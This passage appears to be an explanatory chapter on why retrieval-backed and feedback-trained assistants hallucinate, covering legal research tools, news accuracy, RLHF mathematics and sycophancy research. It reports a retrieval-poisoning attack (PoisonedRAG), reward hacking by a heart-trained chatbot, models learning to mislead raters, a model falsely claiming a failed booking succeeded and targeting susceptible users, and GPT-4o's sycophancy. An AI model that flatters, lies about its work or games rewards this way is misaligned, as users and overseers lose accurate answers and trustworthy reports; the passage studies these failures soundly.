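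The wording of the prompt changes how much the model relies on the documents, but it doesn't help the model work out which answer is true. A strict instruction to rely on them is therefore risky for an assistant that reads arbitrary web pages. Even with that instruction, the model can still misread the documents or fill gaps from memory.

The developer can test whether the assistant is drawing on memory by changing a fact in a private copy of the manual, for instance by giving the P200 a seven-year warranty. If the assistant still answers "three years", it isn't using only the sources.

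### Wrong, stale and planted sources

An answer that repeats an error from its source still looks grounded. It will pass a check against the supplied passages, as well as a check that those passages contain enough information to answer the question. To catch the error, the developer has to compare the source with something more authoritative.

Outdated documents are a particular problem for search because last year's manual and this year's have nearly identical wording. Their embeddings are also nearly identical, so the date has to come from the document's metadata. The safest fix is to remove superseded versions from the index or to filter documents by date before passing them to the model.

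Filtering citations after the model has written its answer can make errors harder to detect. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another of the legal tools, sometimes stated a rule from a case that a higher court had overruled, without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. This would leave the false statement in place but remove the link that could have shown the user it was wrong.

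Someone may plant a document to mislead the system. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues put false passages into collections of millions of texts. Part of each passage resembled the target question so that the search would find it, and the rest led the model to the attacker's chosen answer. Five passages per question were enough to produce that answer about 90% of the time. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied sources offers no protection, because the false passages are among those sources. Limiting who can add documents helps, as does requiring independent sources to agree. Web search is harder to protect because anyone can publish a page.

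### Legal research tools sold as hallucination-free

Some companies have claimed that their retrieval products solve the problem of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested three products from these two companies between March and May 2024.

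They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that they couldn't pick those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. Another person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed 85% of the time.

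An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did answers that didn't cite sources for their key claims. The last column, derived from the others, excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | ≈21% |
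| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | ≈44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | ≈45% |

GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so retrieval did help. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. It searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, and these didn't cover many of the questions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

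Lexis+ AI and Westlaw needed different repairs because their hallucinations tended to have different causes. According to Magesh and colleagues, poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found relevant cases and then misdescribed them. Some hallucinations had more than one cause, and the researchers had to infer the causes from the lists of retrieved documents.

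The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers meet errors in ordinary use. The rates are also out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older products.

*Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* describes a newer test, in which the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. LLRX reports that in July 2025 the specialist tools were 78–81% accurate, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and lawyers 69%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), so these results don't show whether their products have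 improved.

### Why a real citation can still mislead

LexisNexis's claim about citations was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. But a real document may contradict the statement it is cited to support. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. HalluHard found that newer models with web search also often cited real papers that didn't support their claims.

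Other citations point to text that contains the claim but is misleading out of context. A court opinion describes both sides' arguments before giving the court's decision, so a search can return a paragraph that states the losing argument. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights to digital content they created in the game *Second Life*, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner. Lexis+ AI cited a Missouri case for a law against camping on state land without mentioning that the court had struck down the law in that case.

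A source may also be accurate and current but rely on another source that isn't. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard and cited a case that was still valid. But that case took the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A user would have to check the history of both cases to find the mistake.

A lawyer has to read the cited case to catch errors like these. Showing the exact supporting sentence beside each claim would speed up some of this checking. That wouldn't be enough for the Missouri case, where the reader also needs the court's decision, so the software should show the surrounding text and the document's current status too.

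### News and public information

General chatbots make similar errors about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as outdated information, appeared in 20%. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. The broadcasters collected the answers in mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. The 45% also includes problems such as missing context, so it is not a hallucination rate.

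Tests from 2026 suggest that some of these weaknesses remain. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded answers to 22 of the questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, much as the legal tools cited cases from the wrong jurisdiction. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an overall error rate, but asking them daily can reveal answers that change from day to day.

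In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about those claims. A published correction helps only if the chatbot's search finds it and the model relies on it rather than on pages that repeat the falsehood.

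## Training on ratings from people and users

Feedback training can make a model guess less, or use its sources more carefully, in every later conversation, which a prompt or a document can't do. But it reinforces whatever gets high ratings, and raters often can't tell which answers are true.

### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI set the usual pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure, as described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, has three steps:

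1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
3. The main model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

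The reward model learns from pairs of answers, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer "The pump's warranty lasts three years" and 0.5 to "The pump's warranty lasts five years". The predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. The training penalty is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, if the annotator chose the first answer, and −ln(0.27), or 1.31, if the annotator chose the second. Lowering the average penalty brings the predictions closer to how often people choose each answer.

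Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. The reward model learns which answer people like better, but not whether either is good enough. If both answers in a pair are false, one is still labeled the better answer. The reward model can learn to favor abstention only if some comparisons include an honest "I don't know" and annotators prefer it to a confident guess.

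In the third step, training maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The model in training gives answer y with probability π(y|x), and its starting version gave it with probability π₀(y|x). The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting version, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers unlike any that people rated, where the reward model's scores mean little.

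The best possible solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point, gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model guesses half the time and says "I'm not sure" the other half, and annotators who can't check the guess prefer it in 60% of comparisons. The difference in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The trained model would guess 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1, so a mild preference among raters can make the model guess almost every time.

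Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to avoid training a separate reward model. They rearranged it to express an answer's score in terms of how much more probable that answer has become during training, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers, so a developer can train the language model directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with larger changes where the model has the order wrong. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is simpler and needs less computation because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. It matched or beat the standard method in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But it learns from the same comparisons, so it learns the same mistakes.

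### What annotators and users can see

Ouyang and colleagues' annotators passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but pairs of them agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. The researchers asked annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user when collecting the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A false answer that looked useful could therefore have won some of the training comparisons.

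Random mistakes by annotators largely average out over thousands of comparisons, but shared mistakes don't. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' choices in the same direction, though they have no data yet. A more ordinary shared mistake would occur if no annotator knew the pump's warranty and they all judged the answer by how it sounded.

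Users know what they wanted, and some can test the answer. For example, a customer who follows instructions for repairing a pump soon finds out whether the pump starts. But many users ask a question because they don't know the answer, and the software records only what they choose to do next.

| Signal | Who gives it | What it can reveal | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | Every annotator assigned to the task | Errors that the annotator knows about or has time to check | Limited time and expertise |
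| Thumb or emoji reaction | The few users who bother | Whether the answer pleased the user | Tone and the point in the conversation |
| Edit to a draft | Users who keep the draft | The exact words the user changed | Changes of taste look like corrections |
| Copying or a follow-up message | Many users, without any request for feedback | Whether the answer was useful | Silence could mean anything |

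*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains why implicit feedback, such as whether a user copies an answer, is hard to learn from. A satisfied user may not copy an answer, so a lack of copying doesn't clearly mean the answer failed. Some answers are also more likely than others to prompt a reaction. A customer might copy a long email but would have no reason to copy "three years", however accurate it is.

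Users also often respond negatively when a model rightly refuses a sensitive request, according to *WildReward* (2026), which mined about 186,000 examples of feedback from users' conversations. They may well react the same way to "I don't know", in which case training on their reactions would encourage guessing.

Training a model on users' explanations of what was wrong doesn't always help. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the content of users' follow-up messages as well as on whether they were positive or negative. This improved performance on a set of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

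### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, so a support assistant that gave 10,000 answers a month might get ten hearts. Meta has enough users to learn from such a rare signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

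They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three runs rewarded helpfulness and safety, and two also rewarded the predicted chance of a heart, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. In the online test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
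| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

The increase in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without the improvement the score is meant to measure. Users often add a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

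The online test counted hearts rather than factual errors, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot became more truthful. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart predictions alongside separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety. The training also required considerable computing power, as one round took 256 high-end processors one to two days.

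*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot in public use, advises against using such predictions directly as a reward. The developers found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. An assistant trained this way might stop asking which pump the customer owns. Users also gave many thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, which reproduced the sycophancy problem that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Because users approve of some kinds of task more often than others, the predictor could also score the type of request instead of the quality of the answer. After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

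*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. The pump company could then learn from a customer's report that a repair worked, but not from a thumbs-up on an answer about a warranty term. It could also treat a later complaint about a rejected warranty claim as a sign that the original answer needs checking.

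### Measured effects on factual accuracy

Feedback training has reduced some kinds of hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. They found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. Because the comparison is with the original GPT-3, some of the improvement may come from the example answers in the first step of training rather than from the ratings.

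InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT followed the instruction better than GPT-3. Feedback training can therefore make an abstention prompt more effective.

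Approval is still a poor guide to how much a model knows. Annotators preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters, though the larger model had almost certainly stored more facts. The training also initially lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test how well a model answers questions about a passage, a skill that any system using retrieval needs. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining into the third step.

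OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after feedback training. The two versions scored about the same on average on multiple-choice exam questions. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and feedback training brought a large improvement. The training most likely changed the model's choice of answers more than its knowledge. For instance, it learned to avoid the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, which most raters would recognise as an error. OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data included TruthfulQA questions, and any overlap could have inflated the improvement.

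### Why confidence becomes less reliable

The same report found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. This may be because pretraining penalises overconfidence, while feedback training does not, apart from the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

Suppose a calibrated model answers "three years" in 60% of samples and "five years" in 40%. The reward model scores the first answer 0.41 higher only because of its wording. With β = 0.1, the best solution would give "three years" in about 99% of samples. Across many such questions, the favoured answer would still be right only about 60% of the time. Someone who measured confidence by repeated sampling would conclude that the model was nearly certain.

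Nakkiran and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of calibration in base and post-trained models, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After post-training, more accurate models were not better calibrated, except that a model that is usually right has less room to be overconfident. Their Mistral-7B results suggest that preference training, in that case DPO, harms calibration more than training on example dialogues does.

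This makes consistency checks and stated penalties less reliable for developers, because both depend on the model's confidence. They can work less well with a new version of a model even if it is as accurate as the old one.

### When raters can't see the error

Whether ratings make a model more truthful depends on how often raters notice errors and on how they choose when they don't. Take a pair with one true answer and one false answer. Raters notice the error with probability *d* and then choose the true answer. Otherwise they go by style and choose the false answer with probability *s*. The true answer wins with probability

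d + (1 − d)(1 − s)

If style favours neither answer, *s* is 50%, and even a little checking gives the true answer an advantage. If the false answer sounds more confident and wins 80% of the unchecked comparisons, raters must notice more than 37.5% of the errors for the true answer to win more than half of all comparisons. If they notice fewer, training makes the false answer more common.

Confident wording seems to sway raters. In 2023, Tom Hosking and colleagues had language models write answers with different levels of assertiveness and found that annotators tended to overlook factual errors in the assertive ones. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

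In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder to spot. In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbots and one on judgments of similar arguments. They then paid 35 people to decide within three minutes which answer was correct, paying them more if they were right.

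After training, people approved of the model's answers more often, by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model and 6.0 with the other, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70% with the general reward model and from 41% to 65% with the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing.

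A second task used programming problems, with ten students as judges. The researchers had found that people usually tested a program with only two or three simple cases, so they rewarded a different model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness, and the students accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained model's code was harder to read and passed the students' own tests while failing more thorough ones.

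These results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model being trained received an extract so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it, so it could do little except guess and argue persuasively. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

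Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer Llama 3.1 model, reasoning before the answer, and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer setup but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passages.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, the second reward model or the programming task, so they have not shown that people would be safe from persuasive errors. Wen and colleagues' judges had the passage but only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The size of the original effect is not a reliable estimate for ordinary feedback training. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say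 that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

Both experiments suggest giving the source to any person or model that judges the answers. If the pump company commissions ratings, annotators should see the relevant page of the manual beside each pair of answers, have time to read it, and be able to mark both answers as wrong or impossible to check. The reward model should receive the same page. Without it, the reward model can only learn which kinds of answer annotators tended to approve, and the main model may learn to produce such answers even when the manual contradicts them.

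## How training on approval can produce sycophancy

A support assistant that agrees too readily can repeat a customer's mistake. If a customer with a three-year warranty writes "since the warranty lasts five years", the assistant may accept the false premise and explain how to claim in year four. Or it may correctly answer "three years", then switch to five when the customer objects. In both cases, the model may have had the right answer in its memory or context, so supplying another document won't necessarily help.

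*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured sycophancy in four ways across five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

| Measure | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Suggests a wrong answer, without much confidence | Accuracy falls | Down by as much as 27%, for Llama 2 |
| Pushback | Writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The model drops a correct answer or admits a mistake it didn't make | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions |
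| Mimicry | Names the wrong poet for a famous poem | The model repeats the error without correcting it | Frequent |
| Feedback | Says they like or dislike a text | The model's comments follow the user's opinion | All five models did this |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the errors about poets, because the researchers tested each model only on poems it could attribute correctly when asked directly. The models also backed down when challenged, even after reporting high confidence in their first answer. Biased feedback isn't always a hallucination, since a model can comment warmly on a weak poem without saying anything false.

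Agreement isn't always a fault, because the customer may be right about the warranty. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. To measure this, a developer needs to know whether each user's claim is true.

### What raters reward

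Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in the ratings used for feedback training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict mainly when the user is wrong.

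To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. People who rated the answers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

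In a newer study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. In the Anthropic dataset, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The other pairs were tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

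Much of that preference was harmless because the user was right. But for false claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The datasets differ in both their questions and their raters, so either or both could explain the different results. Even so, the results show that human ratings don't inevitably favor flattery.

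### How training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when feedback training turns such a preference into more sycophancy. They start from the formula Rafailov and colleagues used for the best solution.

Take questions in which the user states a false belief. Before feedback training, the model agrees with a share *p* of these beliefs and corrects the rest. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns the same reward, r_A, and every correction earns r_C. The rate of agreement after training is then

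new rate = p × e^(k × r_A) / (p × e^(k × r_A) + (1 − p) × e^(k × r_C))

Here *k* is the optimisation strength, which is 1/β in the earlier formula for feedback training. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, agreement earns 1 point more and *k* is 1, the new rate is

(0.3 × 2.718) / (0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7) = 54%

| Which answer earns 1 point more | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
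| Agreement | 54% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| Correction | 14% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The same training can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on whether agreement or correction receives more reward. A one-point reward advantage for agreement corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If they chose it only 56% of the time, in line with the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found, the advantage would be 0.24 points. The agreement rate would then rise from 30% to 35% at *k* = 1, but to 83% at *k* = 10.

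The starting rate also matters. If a model has learned the facts well and agrees with a false belief only 1% of the time, a one-point gap would raise that rate to 2.7% at *k* = 1. A low starting rate gives little protection under strong optimisation, because the rate would be over 99% at *k* = 10.

In practice, rewards vary within each group, and a few high-scoring answers can make a group more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose every correction earns 0.5 points, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn nothing and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 3. Agreement then averages only 0.3 points, but at *k* = 1 its rate would still rise from 30% to 43%, because training shifts the model towards the charming answers. With very weak optimisation, the rate would fall slightly. A developer who checks only average rewards could therefore miss the rise in agreement.

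Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers were rewarded more and fell on the others.

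This experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect, but not the exact percentages in the worked case. The formula assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, which real training only approximates. To measure the reward gaps, the researchers instructed the model to agree with the user or correct them, so its answers may differ from those it would normally write.

### When users supply the reward

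OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy in a product. The company released it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which OpenAI said had been holding sycophancy in check.

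A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can increase sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores correcting the user 0.5 points higher than agreeing, while thumbs ratings score agreeing 1 point higher. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the combined reward, correcting still leads by 0.2 points (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1). At 40%, agreeing leads by 0.1 points. Training starts to increase sycophancy once thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the reward.

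OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company asked testers to focus on tone and style but gave them no specific instructions about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a live comparison liked it, and OpenAI released it. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release the model. Testing the model separately on questions with false premises could have provided a check that didn't depend on what users liked. OpenAI later said that problems with a model's behaviour should block a launch, as Simon Willison noted on his blog.

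We can't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings from this episode, because OpenAI thought that several changes together caused the problem. But there is reason to be especially careful with users' ratings of their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to share the mistake in the question. Chatbot Arena's large gap for false moral claims fits this conjecture, though its overall gap is no larger than the Anthropic dataset's.

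Training on approval can also produce more extreme behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In a booking task, the model learned to tell users that it had made a reservation when the booking system had failed. This earned good ratings because the simulated users rated the conversation before they could discover the lie.

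The models could also learn to target susceptible users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful behaviour, a model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Extra safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers wrote the users' susceptibility into the simulation, so the study shows that this kind of targeting is possible but doesn't measure how often it would occur with real users.

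### Sycophancy before feedback training

Many models yield to users before feedback training begins, so that training can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 model lineages from early pretraining to a released model, using 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

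Their main test used moral questions, such as whether it was acceptable to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint started from the same one. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers measured yielding as the reversal rate after disagreement minus the rate after a neutral remark. They needed the neutral remark as a control because one early checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B reversed its verdict 46% of the time without any pressure.

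Models began to yield at different points in training. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions, well before feedback training. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B yielded little until its developers trained it on example dialogues, which raised the figure from 10 to 27 points.

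Post-training increased yielding in some models and reduced it in others. The median size of the change between a base model and its released version was 11 points. Of two assistants built from the same OLMo-3 7B base, the ordinary assistant yielded less than the base and the reasoning model yielded more.

These results weaken the claim that feedback training creates sycophancy, but they don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' account, in which training amplifies agreement only if agreement earns more reward, and otherwise reduces it. Huang and Cai's measure also differs from factual sycophancy because they gave each model both possible first verdicts, so a reversal could correct a bad verdict as well as abandon a good one. They used factual claims as a check, but only at selected checkpoints.

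A smaller study suggests that the two kinds of factual error can have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and the shift was larger when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model, including on questions where both had been equally confident.

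That second finding partly conflicts with Huang and Cai's, possibly because Yao and colleagues had models defend correct answers the models had chosen themselves, while Huang and Cai had models defend verdicts the researchers had written. For the pump assistant, the results would mean that a model might accept a customer's false premise because of its pretraining and give in to an objection because of its later training.

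Post-training also affects which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict the questions on which the released Tülu-3 70B would yield most. Predictions from its previous training stage were 90% correct, compared with 50% for predictions from a different assistant built on the same base. A developer therefore can't assume that weak points found in one model will also appear in another with the same base.

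### Whether newer models are more sycophantic

Two large comparisons from 2026 seem to disagree about the trend in sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how much money to share with another person, and the option the user was leaning towards. All the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The share of supporting arguments has shown no significant trend since 2024, with an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year.

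In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Only three effects had become stronger, including the tendency to praise work more when the user likes it. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had "expired", meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained in the latest models. These included the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged, so the results don't show a general rise in sycophancy.

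| Study | What counts as sycophancy | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More arguments for the user's leaning than against it | None since 2024 |
| Queen and Zou | Praise that follows the user's preference | Stronger than first reported |
| Queen and Zou | Dropping a correct answer when challenged | Mostly gone |

The definitions can explain much of the disagreement. A model can learn to defend a fact and become more generous about a user's poem without either change affecting how it argues about sharing money. Conlon and Schwardmann also looked only at the first reply, so their test contains no pushback. They counted replies with no arguments on either side, about 27% of the total, as evenly balanced, which could hide some differences between models.

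The decline in dropped answers matters most for factual accuracy. It fits how developers now train models, since a wrong answer to a factual question is easier to detect and penalise than excessive praise. Recent evidence also shows frequent sycophancy on questions without a checkable answer. Anthropic's figures, quoted by Willison, show that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. In *ELEPHANT*, which presented 11 models with moral conflicts from each side in turn, the models told both parties in 48% of cases that they were not in the wrong.

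Longer conversations are a harder test of factual accuracy than a single challenge. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which users kept repeating a falsehood. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. Yao and colleagues also cite studies in which repeated pushback overturned more answers, including one with conversations of up to 25 turns. A support assistant that passes a test with one objection should therefore also be tested with a customer who objects five or ten times.

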